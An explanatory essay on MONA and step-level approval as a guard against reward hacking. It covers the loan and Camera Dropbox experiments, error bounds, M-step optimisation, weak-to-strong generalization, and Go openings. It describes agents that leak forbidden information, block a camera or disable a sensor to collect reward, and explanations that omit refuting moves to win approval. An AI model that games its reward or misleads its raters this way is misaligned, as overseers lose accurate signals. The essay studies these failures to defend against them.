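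A prediction market can reward a hack even if no rater is confused in this way. Suppose traders in the loan task bet on the reward each summary will lead to. They should expect about 0.4 for an ordinary summary. If some notice that a summary gives away nationality, they will bet on a figure closer to 1, because the market pays them for forecasting the reward, not for reporting a broken rule. A developer who uses the market price as approval will then reward the hack without knowing it exists. Farquhar and colleagues themselves use the loan task to warn of this danger. Lindner thought a market might still work if no traders saw the hack, but could fail if some did.

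Filan drew the more general lesson that a rater is dangerous when they foresee a plan's good result but not the bad route to it. They might see, for example, that a new corporate structure will make a profit without seeing that the profit will come from something disreputable. A rater who does not realise that a hack would succeed has no reason to approve of the preparations for it, and one who realises this but also understands why the hack is wrong will not approve of them either. Improving a rater's foresight can therefore make their scores less safe until they understand enough to object.

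Lindner doubted that this happens often when a person thinks a plan through, because the person would have to be very good at predicting the future and still miss what was wrong with the plan's method. The prediction market was the only convincing example he could think of. Filan suggested another, in which the agent delegates part of its task to a computer program, a company or another person. The rater may correctly predict that the delegate will achieve its goal without being able to tell how. Developers could forbid delegation, but it would be hard to define, since even talking to friends can be a way of getting something done.

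Lindner replied that this rater has in effect approved anything that achieves the stated goal in advance, so the outcome signal is already present in the rating of the current step. He called this the key problem in choosing an approval signal and did not think his team had a general answer. His doubts about the intermediate rater are most convincing for short plans that a person can follow from start to finish. In longer tasks, people routinely rely on others whose methods they never examine to deliver results, so Filan's case may be common there.

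### The price of a more accurate rater

Raters might avoid the problem with the novel by predicting in less detail, since someone who cannot imagine the later paragraphs in detail cannot fall for the propaganda in them. Ngo answers that a rater with such vague predictions also cannot reward a plan that depends on details. An agent that builds a rocket has to make particular nuts and bolts months before it uses them, and the rater can approve of making them only by foreseeing what they are for. Ngo thinks vague predictions are unlikely to spoil manipulative plans while leaving useful ones intact, because engineering generally depends on exact details more than persuasion does.

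The strength of this argument depends on the kind of detail the rater needs. To approve a bolt, a rater has to know what it will hold together, but does not have to imagine reading a persuasive text. For some tasks, then, predictions may be detailed enough to be useful without exposing the rater to manipulation. A plan for a bestselling novel is harder to judge, because the novel's success depends on its effect on readers, which the rater has to predict.

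If a rater's predictions are too inaccurate, developers can let the rater see more of what happens, but the agent then gains by influencing what the rater sees. In the loan task, the frozen model predicted a summary's effect on the reward more accurately than the monitor did, which is why it also rewarded summaries that revealed nationality.

If the final reward is exactly what the developers want, the returning incentives do little harm, but ordinary RL would also work in that case. When a result can look good without being good, a rater who corrects their predictions by looking at results will also start approving steps that only make the results look good, unless they understand how the agent produced the results.

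## How a rater's errors reach the trained agent

A rater who relies on foresight alone will get some ratings wrong, and the agent learns from those as readily as from the right ones. Perfect ratings lead to the best possible policy, as the theorem on ideal approval shows. If the ratings are only nearly right, RL theory still gives a bound on how much worse than that policy the agent can do, but the bound grows with the number of steps in the task.

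### From one wrong rating to a whole episode

Suppose every rating is within ε of Q*, and the agent always takes the action with the highest rating. It will choose a worse action only if the rater has underrated the best one, overrated the other, or both. Each error is at most ε, so in any one choice, the Q* of the action taken is at most 2ε below that of the best action.

In a game, the value of a move can be the probability of winning after it. If ε is 0.02, a rater might give 0.58 to a move that wins 60% of the time and 0.59 to a move that wins 57% of the time. The agent then plays the weaker move, which lowers its probability of winning by 0.03, compared with a maximum possible loss of 0.04.

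The performance difference lemma, from *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002), shows how such losses add up. In words, the difference between the expected returns of two policies is the sum of the advantages, measured against one policy, of the actions that the other policy takes in the states it reaches. If we compare the agent with the optimal policy, the agent's total loss is the expected value of

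[V*(s₁) − Q*(s₁, a₁)] + [V*(s₂) − Q*(s₂, a₂)] + …,

with one term for each of the H steps. V*(s) is the value of the best action in state s, and the states and actions are those on the agent's own route. Each term is what the agent would lose by that one action if it played perfectly from then on. In the two-step task, an agent that plays "odd" and then "ordinary" loses nothing on the first step and 8 on the second, which is the whole gap between its return of 2 and the best return of 10.

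The lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma* proves the result by separating the first step's term from the gap that remains in the next state, then repeating this for each later step. Each term is at most 2ε, so an episode of H steps loses at most 2εH. In a discounted task, later losses count for less, and the total is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), a form of the bound that Satinder Singh and Richard Yee published in 1994. At a discount of 0.99, it equals 200ε, the same as for an undiscounted task of 100 steps.

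Consider a game in which the agent makes 100 moves against a fixed opponent. If every rating is within 0.001 of the true probability of winning, the agent's probability of winning is at most 0.2 below that of perfect play. If perfect play would win 90% of games, the agent wins at least 70%. With a maximum rating error ε of 0.02, the bound is 4, which is uninformative because a probability cannot fall by more than 1. For a game of this length, the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.005, or half a percentage point.

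The bound is a worst case, and actual losses can be much smaller. If errors of 0.02 can change the agent's choice on at most ten moves in any game, the other 90 add no loss and the limit falls from 4 to 0.4. Errors that affect every action in a state equally also cause no loss, because they don't change the order of the ratings. The rater who scores "odd" at 2 instead of 10 has an error of 8, which gives a bound of 32 for two steps, but the agent loses only 4.

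### Random, systematic and sought-out errors

The bound treats all errors of the same size alike, but in training it matters a lot whether an error is random. A tired rater might give the same move 0.55 one day and 0.65 another. If such errors average out to zero, a model fitted to many ratings will come close to the right value. Averaging 100 independent ratings reduces the typical error to a tenth.

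If each of many actions is rated only once, an agent that picks the highest-rated action will tend to pick an overrated one, even when the rater has no bias towards any action. Suppose 20 equally good moves each receive one rating with a typical random error of 0.02. The highest rating will be about 0.037 too high on average.

Collecting more ratings does not remove systematic errors. The rater who sees no use in "follow-up" will score "odd" at 2 every time, so a larger dataset only teaches the agent this mistake more reliably. More raters help only if some of them know about "follow-up".

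Training can also lead the agent to errors that are too rare for developers to notice. In a state with 1,000 possible actions, a rater might judge 999 correctly but give the highest rating to a disastrous one. A developer who checks 100 ratings at random has about a 90% chance of missing the error, but an agent that searches the actions thoroughly will take the disastrous action every time. The ε in the bound therefore has to cover the largest error on any action the agent could choose, which can be large even when the average error is low.

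This problem can get worse as training continues. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* cites work by Gao and colleagues on learned reward models, which stand in for a more trusted measure of performance. As training further optimises the learned model's reward, performance on the trusted measure first rises and then falls. Myopic optimisation still lets the agent exploit errors, but only those it can exploit within one step.

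### When a later step can repair a mistake

Some wrongly approved steps do little harm. Rohin Shah, one of MONA's developers, gives an example in the discussion under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues. An agent is booking a restaurant table, and an inattentive overseer approves a click on the "Menu" link. The agent should then go back, and the overseer should approve that. Next, the agent should click "Book", since the overseer can now see the history and shouldn't immediately repeat the mistake. Shah expects the agent to be somewhat inefficient and sometimes click the wrong link, but not to be useless.

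The lemma leads to the same conclusion, because it counts as an action's error only the loss that perfect play afterwards could not recover. Here that loss is the time spent on two extra clicks. Shah would also let the overseer see the page a click leads to before scoring the click. He considers this safe and expects it to prevent many such errors. He took no position on how the agent would compare with one trained on outcome reward.

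His example only works if the error is a lapse of attention. If the overseer overrates the "Menu" link every time, the agent may go back and forth between the two pages until the episode ends and never book a table, even though each mistake does little harm by itself.

The agent also cannot repair a mistake after an irreversible step. If the overseer approves of a non-refundable booking for the wrong date, no later click recovers the money, and the full loss counts against that one action in the lemma.

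A good step that the agent never takes is harder to detect. In the two-step task, "safe" ends the episode, so the agent has no later chance to make up for avoiding "odd". The rater learns nothing from the episode either, because they see an agent that did what they approved of and earned 6. They might recognise the value of "follow-up" if the agent reached the second state, but an agent trained on their ratings no longer goes there.

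### M-step optimisation

Developers can rely less on ratings by letting real rewards flow back over a limited number of steps. Farquhar and colleagues call this M-step myopia. The agent maximises the expected value of

r(now) + r(next step) + … + approval of the state reached after M steps,

where the sum includes M real rewards, and discounts apply as usual. With M = 1 this is MONA, and when M is the length of the episode it is ordinary RL. Reducing the discount also makes an agent more short-sighted, but a distant reward then keeps a small influence. M-step optimisation counts nearby rewards in full and gives no direct weight to any reward after the limit.

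Setting M to 2 solves the two-step task even with the poor rater. The agent adds the real payoffs of 0 and 10 and no longer uses the rater's score of 2 for "odd". But the agent would also learn to play "odd" if doing so disabled the payoff sensor.

A longer horizon also improves the error bound if the agent carries out each plan of M steps before making another. Only the approval at the end of a plan can be wrong, so each plan loses at most 2ε. An episode contains about H/M plans, so the total loss is at most 2εH/M. In the game with 100 moves and an ε of 0.02, plans of 20 moves reduce the bound from 4 to 0.2. An agent that replans after every move lacks this guarantee, because each new plan may depend on a different wrong rating.

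In practice, optimising over several steps often helps. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that such methods have done clearly better than one-step methods in experiments, notably in systems that combine RL with tree search.

Planning more steps ahead does not always bring more reward, though. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step task, with no approval, in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce these totals. The first path leads by 1 to −1 after one step but trails by −9 to 9 after two. It is better overall because of the third reward, which neither agent considers, so the one-step agent chooses correctly by luck. An agent that optimised over all three steps would always find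 the better path, as would either of these agents if it received correct approval at the end of its plan.

However many steps ahead an agent plans, it still needs good approval from the rater. *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) studies agents that choose experiments by what they expect to observe within a set number of steps. It proves that for any such limit, an adversary can design a task in which the useful result lies one step beyond it. The proof does not apply to agents whose scores include a separate value for what lies beyond the limit. In M-step optimisation, the rater supplies that value.

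Even with a limit on M, a reward outside a step's horizon can also affect that step indirectly. With M = 2, the value of the present step depends on what the agent will do at the next one, and the agent has learned that behaviour from rewards that reach one step further. Farquhar and colleagues find the effect hard to predict, but think it is probably more benign than optimising for those rewards directly.

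### Learning from an expert who gives values

Research on imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert, has studied a similar problem without the concern about reward hacking. An agent that only copies an expert's actions does not learn which deviations are harmless and which are disastrous. In their 2014 paper *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proposed training the agent on estimates of how well the task goes if the expert takes over after a given action. To get these estimates, the learner acts for a while and tries an action, and then the expert finishes the task.

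The agent's behaviour determines which states the rater has to judge. This matters because the sum in the performance difference lemma runs over the states the agent reaches. A rater who is accurate only in situations people usually get into may be badly wrong in the ones the agent gets into.

These values are calculated as if the expert takes over after the rated action, so they support a weaker guarantee than Q* does. If each rating is within ε of the expert's action value, the agent does at most 2εH worse than the expert, and may do better. The method still depends on outcomes, because the expert finishes the task in the real environment.

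*Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, which Wen Sun, Drew Bagnell and Byron Boots published in 2018, connects the best horizon to the expert's accuracy. Looking one step ahead is enough if the expert's values are perfect. For imperfect values, they construct tasks in which a one-step learner's loss grows with both the size of the error and the effective length of the task, so a tighter proof could not remove the factor of H from the bound. Their guarantee improves as the learner optimises over more real steps before relying on the expert's estimate.

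In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Ching-An Cheng, Andrey Kolobov and Adith Swaminathan blend reward from outcomes with an adviser's foresight, using a number λ between 0 and 1 to set the balance. They multiply the discount factor by λ and add the adviser's estimate of the next state's value to the reward, weighted by 1 − λ. When λ is 0, the agent maximises its immediate reward plus the adviser's estimate, and when λ is 1, it ignores the adviser. Farquhar and colleagues describe the method as formally similar to theirs, though its purpose is to improve exploration and learning.

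In Cheng and colleagues' analysis, a smaller λ shortens the horizon, which makes the task easier to learn but lets the adviser's errors bias the result. A larger λ reduces that bias but requires more data. So the better the adviser, the shorter the horizon should be. When reward hacking is possible, a long horizon has a further drawback, which more data will not reduce.

### Noise and horizon in Camera Dropbox

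Farquhar and colleagues tested this trade-off in Camera Dropbox, a simulated world based on an idea by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. An agent moves around a grid, usually 4 by 4 squares, and can push two boxes towards a hole in one corner. The developers want it to push exactly one box into the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

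The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, up to a limit of 50 steps. The developers' true preferences give 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box, but the agent doesn't receive that reward. To simulate a rater, the researchers calculated the best policy under the true preferences and used its value function as approval. They then added random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation that varied between experiments from 0 to 0.9.

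A standard deviation of 0.9 is about 45 times as large as the difference the agent needs to detect. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01, so moving towards the hole instead of away from it changes the correct value by only about 0.02. As the paper describes it, the noise also becomes part of a fixed approval function, so the agent cannot average it away, and these random errors affect training as systematic errors would.

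With perfect approval and a horizon of one step, the agent learned the intended behaviour. Longer horizons made hacking more common. As noise in the approval increased, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but the researchers could still find a horizon that gave strong performance without hacking. The intended solution takes fewer steps than the hack, so a horizon can be long enough for the solution but too short for the hack. A longer horizon can also add the real reward of 1 for the first box to the sum, which helps outweigh the noise.

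In one variant of the experiment, the grid contained four semi-translucent boxes, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without hacking. Changing the size of the grid made no qualitative difference. Farquhar and colleagues point out that developers of a real system would not know how complex the hack was, and would have to choose a horizon cautiously.

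When the researchers removed approval altogether, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval did. A very poor rater can therefore be worse for safety than no rater, possibly because strong noise sometimes happens to favour a state from which the agent can reach the hack.

These results are less direct evidence about M-step optimisation than they appear, because the appendix describes adding approval to the reward and then calculating M steps ahead. This would count approval at every step within the horizon instead of once at the end. A longer horizon would then increase the influence of both the real rewards and the ratings.

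Most of these experiments used an exact calculation on a table of states. Farquhar and colleagues also trained a neural network with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. Averaged over ten runs, agents trained using MONA with perfect approval learned to push in one box, while agents trained with ordinary RL learned to block the camera. They also started MONA training from an agent that always hacked. That agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch, so MONA's success in this test cannot be due to the agent never having come across the hack.

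### Replacing the perfect rater with a learned one

In all these cases, the approval came from a correct value function, with or without noise. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, replaced that function with a learned rater. He trained two simple classifiers on examples that each contained a time step, a state and an action. One predicted the probability of the intended behaviour, and the other predicted the probability of the hack. The approval for an action was the first probability minus the second.

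Heath's experiments also include noisy and deliberately wrong versions of the perfect rater. The experiments vary the horizon (one step, four steps or no limit), the number of training examples for the classifiers (512 or 2,048), and the method of calibrating predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies. Training lasted 768, 1,536 or 3,072 steps.

The best learned rater used 512 examples, calibration and a horizon of one step. The table compares its agent with the results for ordinary RL and perfect approval. Heath took those two results from data that MONA's developers had released, rather than training new agents.

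| Training signal | Approximate training steps | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 1,000,000 | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 1,000,000 | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 1,500 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never hacked, but in about 88% of episodes it didn't do the task either. Its average return under the true preferences was −0.363. An agent that wandered around until time ran out in every episode would get −0.5 under the original settings.

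Heath attributes the fall from 99.9% to 11.9% mainly to insufficient training rather than to the learned rater's errors. The other two agents had trained for about 650 times as long as the one with the learned rater. He also warns that the absence of hacking may only mean that the signal was too weak to teach any coherent behaviour, because an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Most configurations were run only once, and the classifiers were much simpler than the raters a practical system would use. Heath says longer training might bring the agent up to the level of perfect approval, or it might bring the hacking back.

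## Whether the agent can outplan its rater

An agent can do worse than its rater because the ratings contain errors. It can also do better, because judging a step and doing a task are different skills. The best performance a training signal can produce, given what its rater can recognise, is its competence ceiling. Three of the rater's abilities might set that ceiling:

- what the rater can do
- what the rater can recognise as good without help
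- what the rater can recognise as good after an explanation

An agent that perfectly imitates the rater's actions can do only as well as the rater. With step approval, the agent can learn better plans if the rater recognizes them as better, which may depend on whether the agent explains itself. In the two-step task, the rater would earn 6, and without an explanation their approval teaches the agent to do the same. If the agent explains that it wants to play "odd" to reach "follow-up", and the rater can confirm that this earns 10, they will score "odd" at 10. The agent can then learn to earn 10 instead of 6, even though the rater is no better at devising plans.

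### One round of approval

Theorem B.4 in the MONA paper compares step approval with imitation. Farquhar and colleagues assume a rater who scores each action by its immediate reward plus the return the rater would expect from taking over at the next state. These scores are the action values of the rater's own policy. The theorem states that an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action does at least as well as the rater from any state.

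The agent chooses the action with the highest score, and the rater's own choice is always one of the available actions, so the agent's advantage over the rater's policy is never negative. By the performance difference lemma, the agent's expected return minus the rater's is the expected sum of these advantages, so the agent's expected return is at least as high as the rater's.

In the two-step task, the agent still learns from the rater's scores to choose "safe" first. If training also covers the second state, the agent learns to choose "follow-up" there and would earn 10 from that state, while the rater would earn 2. However, both earn 6 when they start from the beginning of the task.

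Farquhar and colleagues call this a "1-step" improvement on the rater and imitation a "0-step" improvement. The agent gains only in states where the rater would score some action above the one they would take. A rater with no such states would already have an optimal policy, because their policy would satisfy the Bellman equation for Q*. So the theorem guarantees a gain only when the rater can judge an option correctly on seeing it but would not have chosen it. In the second state, for example, the rater recognises that "follow-up" is worth 10 but would have played "ordinary".

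The theorem also assumes that raters know how well they would do from every state. A skilled driver may handle a skid well without being able to say how a particular turn of the wheel would end. An agent may do better by imitating such a rater than by seeking their approval, because the rater is better at acting than at judging actions.

### Repeated rounds

After one round, the agent is better than the rater in the second state but never goes there. More rounds don't help as long as the rater imagines finishing the task in their usual way, because "odd" scores 2 every time. If the rater instead assumes that the improved agent will finish the task, "odd" scores 0 + 10 = 10, and in the second round the agent learns to play "odd" and then "follow-up".

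| Training | Return from the start | Return from the second state |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the rater | 6 | 2 |
| Approval that assumes the rater continues, any number of rounds | 6 | 10 |
| Approval that assumes the agent continues, two rounds | 10 | 10 |

This alternation between valuing the current policy and switching to the highest-valued action in each state is a standard RL method called policy iteration. In a task with H steps, it reaches an optimal policy after at most H rounds, because each round makes one more step optimal, starting from the last. The proof for ideal approval also works back from the last step.

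In principle, repeated approval therefore puts no fixed limit on how well the agent can plan. It starts from the rater's own plans, and each round can build on the agent's latest policy. But the rater has to predict how an agent that plays better than they do would continue, and the gap between them grows with every round. By the last rounds of a 100-move game, the rater would have to know what each position is worth to a nearly perfect player.

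The guarantee in Theorem B.4 can also fail if the rater is too optimistic about the agent. Suppose the rater assumes that the agent has learned "follow-up", but it still plays "ordinary". The rater scores "odd" at 10, the agent plays it, and the episode ends with a return of 2, whereas imitating the rater would have returned 6.

The rater might learn what the agent will do next from its explanation, or from records of how earlier agents did from the second state. If the agent exaggerates, the records are more reliable than its explanation, but they contain outcomes. If "follow-up" gets a reward of 10 only because "odd" has disabled a sensor, the records will still show a 10. A rater who trusts them will give "odd" a 10 in the next round, and the agent will learn the hack. Each round then passes the reward back by one step, much as ordinary RL does. MONA's ban on observed outcomes seems to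 exclude such records, so the rater has to understand why the agent's continuation would be better than their own.

### Is a good plan easier to recognise than to devise?

Farquhar and colleagues think that step approval can let an agent outperform its rater because plans are easier to evaluate than to devise and carry out. This is clearly true of some problems. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute or two.

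David Lindner told Filan that he finds it much easier to evaluate a research proposal than to come up with one. When he advises students, he often sees an idea that he thinks someone should definitely pursue but that he would not have had himself. He concludes that his feedback could train an agent to do research much better than he does, and that feedback from stronger researchers could improve the agent further.

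Suppose one plan in 200 is excellent. A person who thinks of three plans has about a 1.5% chance of including an excellent one, but an agent that proposes 1,000 has a chance of more than 99%. If the rater recognises every excellent plan and is never fooled, the agent will do far better than the rater could alone. But suppose the rater also mistakes 1% of the other plans for excellent ones. The rater will then call about 15 of the 1,000 proposals excellent, and only about five of them will be. Because excellent plans are rare, the rater has to be much more accurate than seems necessary when judging a few plans by ordinary people.

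In Lindner's example, he judges research proposals, but he did not say how the research turned out. A proposal also normally states what the researchers want to find out, how they will do it and why it should work, which makes it much easier to judge than a single step towards an unstated plan.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, gave the example of Go programs playing opening moves that people had believed to be bad. A person who sees one of these moves thinks of a reply that seems to refute it, but the program answers with a move the person had not considered. After this happens two or three times, the person realises that the opening move was better than it looked. In Filan's experience, looking about ten moves ahead is often enough to show this, in a game that typically lasts about 200 moves. He thought Move 37 was a less clear example, because observers seemed to make some sense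 of it once they had seen it.

To evaluate one of these opening moves, a rater has to find the replies that make it work. This is the same task as planning the rest of the sequence, so seeing the first move helps the rater little.

An explanation can supply the missing moves, but in a game it also has to cover the opponent's choices. Over ten moves, the opponent replies five times, and if three replies are plausible each time, there are 3⁵ = 243 sequences to check. Over 20 moves there are 59,049, so the rater has to rely on the agent to pick out the ones that matter. An agent rewarded for approval gains by leaving out the reply that refutes its plan. Other long tasks branch too. In a research project, each result affects which experiment should come next, and nobody can write out every possible course in advance.

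How much easier it is to evaluate a plan than to devise one depends on the task. It is much easier when the rater can check the finished work, or when the plan has few branches and its author can explain it. The difference is smaller when the value of a step depends on later steps that the rater would have to work out themselves.

Filan proposed an experiment to measure how capable an agent can become when trained on approval. Developers would train a Go program on the position judgements of a player of about 5-dan amateur strength, which is good but far below professional level, and see how much stronger the program became. They could then let the rater look a few moves ahead. Lindner liked the idea and expected that an agent could reach a significantly superhuman level with myopic training and a good approval signal, though it would miss some exceptional moves. He did not claim that it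 would match an agent trained on well-specified outcome reward.

### Doing better without a better plan

An agent can also outperform its rater while using only plans the rater already knows, by working faster and avoiding lapses. Suppose a clerk knows the right choice at every step of a 50-step procedure but slips on 5% of steps. The clerk will finish without a slip only about 8% of the time. If the clerk's ratings favour the right choice on average, an agent that always takes the highest-rated action will make no slips.

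Many people who make different mistakes can provide a similar benefit. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. The networks were given only the written moves and the result, not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Networks trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, but the network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

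The improvement depended on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a network chooses something other than its most likely output. At a temperature of 1, the network plays each move about as often as the players it learned from did, including their blunders. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such a network cannot beat the best of those players, because its expected result is the average of theirs. Near a temperature of 0, it almost always plays the most common move, as if the players had voted. If 101 players each have a 60% chance of finding the better of two moves, and their errors are independent, the majority will find it about 98% of the time.

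Lowering the temperature raised the 1000-limit network's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some. It mostly removed occasional large blunders. Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to the less varied moves of players rated up to 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same is not true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. Stronger players more often share their remaining weaknesses, so a vote cannot remove them. They caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert could not.

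In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend this work to cases where most sources share an error. They trained models on statements by simulated experts about a fictional world. In one experiment, each of 100 experts was right about only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest. The model still answered more than 80% of questions correctly. In another, most experts could be wrong about a topic as long as the few who understood it wrote about it more often. With enough such specialists, the model answered almost every question correctly, even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Something similar might work for ratings if the few raters who know about "follow-up" are the ones who rate "odd".

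Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that required two facts known to different experts, so no single expert could answer them. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, and more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate fact. This result comes closest to a plan that no rater would have produced. Similarly, one rater might know that "odd" leads to the second state, and another that "follow-up" earns a reward of 10 there, while neither sees any use in "odd".

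But the training data contained no answers to the combined questions, and the experts in this experiment never stated anything false. The model had to supply missing answers, whereas an agent trained on both raters' low scores for "odd" would have to overrule those scores. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

### Weak teachers and strong students

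Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a student that does overrule its teacher. They trained a small language model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the student recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of the large model trained on correct answers − teacher's accuracy).

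If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70%, and the large model with correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the weakest teachers were about as capable as GPT-2. On 22 standard language datasets, the largest students typically recovered about half the gap. With the smallest teacher, the largest student recovered about 25%, or nearly 80% when training also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the teacher was slightly weaker, and almost nothing when it was much weaker. Burns and colleagues improved the chess results by training a series of models, each a little larger than the one that labelled its data.

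The task most relevant to step approval was predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. On that task, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and training through a series of models did not help.

Burns and colleagues attribute the successes to how much a large student model had already learned from its initial training on text. The teacher's labels therefore only need to indicate which task the student should do, and the student can then correctly answer some questions that the teacher got wrong. But people wrote that text, so the knowledge that let the student outperform its teacher was largely human knowledge. The experiment does not test whether a student could find a plan that no human would recognise as good.

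They also warn that a student will copy its teacher's systematic errors if these are easy to learn. With unlimited labels, simple training would make the student imitate its teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap. On the chatbot data, when the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once.

Later theory supports this warning in simplified settings. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) found in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that when data are plentiful, a student corrects its teacher's labels early in training but can lose some of the benefit if training goes on too long. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) prove in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that in a form of linear regression, the student beats its teacher only if the number of labels falls within a certain range. With too few labels,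 the student learns too little, and with too many, it also learns the teacher's noise.

The improvement within such limits can be large. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) describes a case in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error reduces the student's to about a quarter. However, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) distinguishes a teacher's random variation, which a student can filter out, from information the teacher's structure prevents it from representing. In the paper's linear regression model, the lack of that information limits the student's performance, even when the student could have learned it from better labels.

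For step approval, the student corresponds to a model that developers fit to the rater's scores. This model may correct the rater's isolated mistakes by applying the pattern in the other ratings. But if the rater consistently undervalues plans whose benefits come late, the model will learn to undervalue them too. An agent that receives the rater's actual score for every action has even less protection, because no model corrects even the isolated mistakes.

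### When every rater makes the same mistake

Using several supervisors does not remove an error that all of them share. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) analyse how a student should combine labels from several weak supervisors, for a class of linear learning methods. They start from the finding that a student copies the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student's error is 3 when it cannot represent their largest error and 6 when it can.

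We can't know which errors the student will copy without knowing what the errors are. Disagreement between raters shows only how their errors differ. If the true value were higher and every rater's error were lower by the same amount, all the labels would stay the same. Suppose every rater scores "odd" at 2. The true value might be 2, with no error, or it might be 10, with a shared error of −8. Giving some raters more weight than others would not help, because any weighted average of these scores is also 2.

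Li and Cai show that a limited number of correct labels can be enough to determine which supervisors a student should trust. For "odd", a correct label would be a score of 10, which someone could supply only by working out the plan or seeing it played. Without that label, an agent could prefer "odd" for good reason only if it had relevant knowledge from elsewhere. Even then, training on the raters' scores would push it back towards "safe".

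## What Go, chess and backgammon show about expert foresight

For most long tasks, nobody has a correct score against which to check a rater's judgement of what is "odd". Board games are an exception because the rules determine who has won, and superhuman programs can estimate how much each move helped. Researchers can therefore compare an expert's judgement of a move with an estimate close to its true value, and ask how many moves ahead the expert would have had to look to judge it correctly.

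The best Go programs are far stronger than human experts. Elo ratings express a player's strength as a number, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reports that no human Go player has passed 3,900, while the program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Taken literally, these ratings mean the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against it. The program's rating comes from games against other programs, because human opponents would simply lose.

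### Move 37

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's on the fourth. Players generally avoided such moves because they help the opponent secure territory along the side. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Cade Metz, who covered the match for *Wired*, wrote that one English-language commentator called the move very strange and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous October, told Metz that it was not a human move and called it beautiful.

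The 1 in 10,000 figure is a forecast of whether a person would play the move, which is different from how highly they would rate it on seeing it. Farquhar and colleagues make the stronger claim that no human overseer could have predicted how advantageous the move was. Filan was less sure of this after watching the video of the match. Lee was away from the table when AlphaGo moved, and when he came back he thought about the move for a long time instead of treating it as a blunder.

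Filan thought a good amateur would not have favoured move 37, but that a top professional might have. Lindner suggested that a team of experts could have debated the move and approved it. Filan accepted that the experts would not have called it a blunder, but he doubted they would have seen why it was the best move.

That doubt matters because experts who rated move 37 even slightly below a familiar move would keep the agent from ever playing it. But the agent would lose only the difference between the two moves' true values, which might be a few hundredths of a win. Move 37 is therefore good evidence that step approval can miss an excellent move, but poor evidence of how much strength a program would lose overall. It is also a favourable example. Filan notes that modern Go programs also rate it highly, but that they don't do so for all of AlphaGo's other strange moves.

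A program can surprise an expert without being trained on outcome reward. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* describes the second game of Garry Kasparov's 1997 match against the chess computer Deep Blue. Its patient positional play surprised Kasparov so much that he accused IBM of cheating. Deep Blue was strong mainly because it searched enormous numbers of positions and judged them by criteria that people had written.

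### Openings that experts had ruled out

Go players often open on the 4-4 point in a corner, four lines from each edge. The opponent can then invade the corner at the 3-3 point. Teachers long warned against doing this early, because the invader gains only a little territory in the corner while the other player builds a wall facing the rest of the board. AlphaGo's successors did invade early, and from 2017 many professionals copied them.

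The experts' mistake resembles that of the rater who gives "odd" a 2. They usually assumed that the invader would play a short exchange on the second line, which strengthens the wall. The programs left that exchange out, so the wall kept weaknesses that the invader could use later. The fighting in the corner takes roughly ten moves, which fits Filan's estimate of how much lookahead corrects most misjudged openings. But an expert who looked ten moves ahead along the usual continuation would have confirmed the wrong verdict. To correct it, they also had to find the better continuation and judge what a weaker wall would be worth over the rest of the game.

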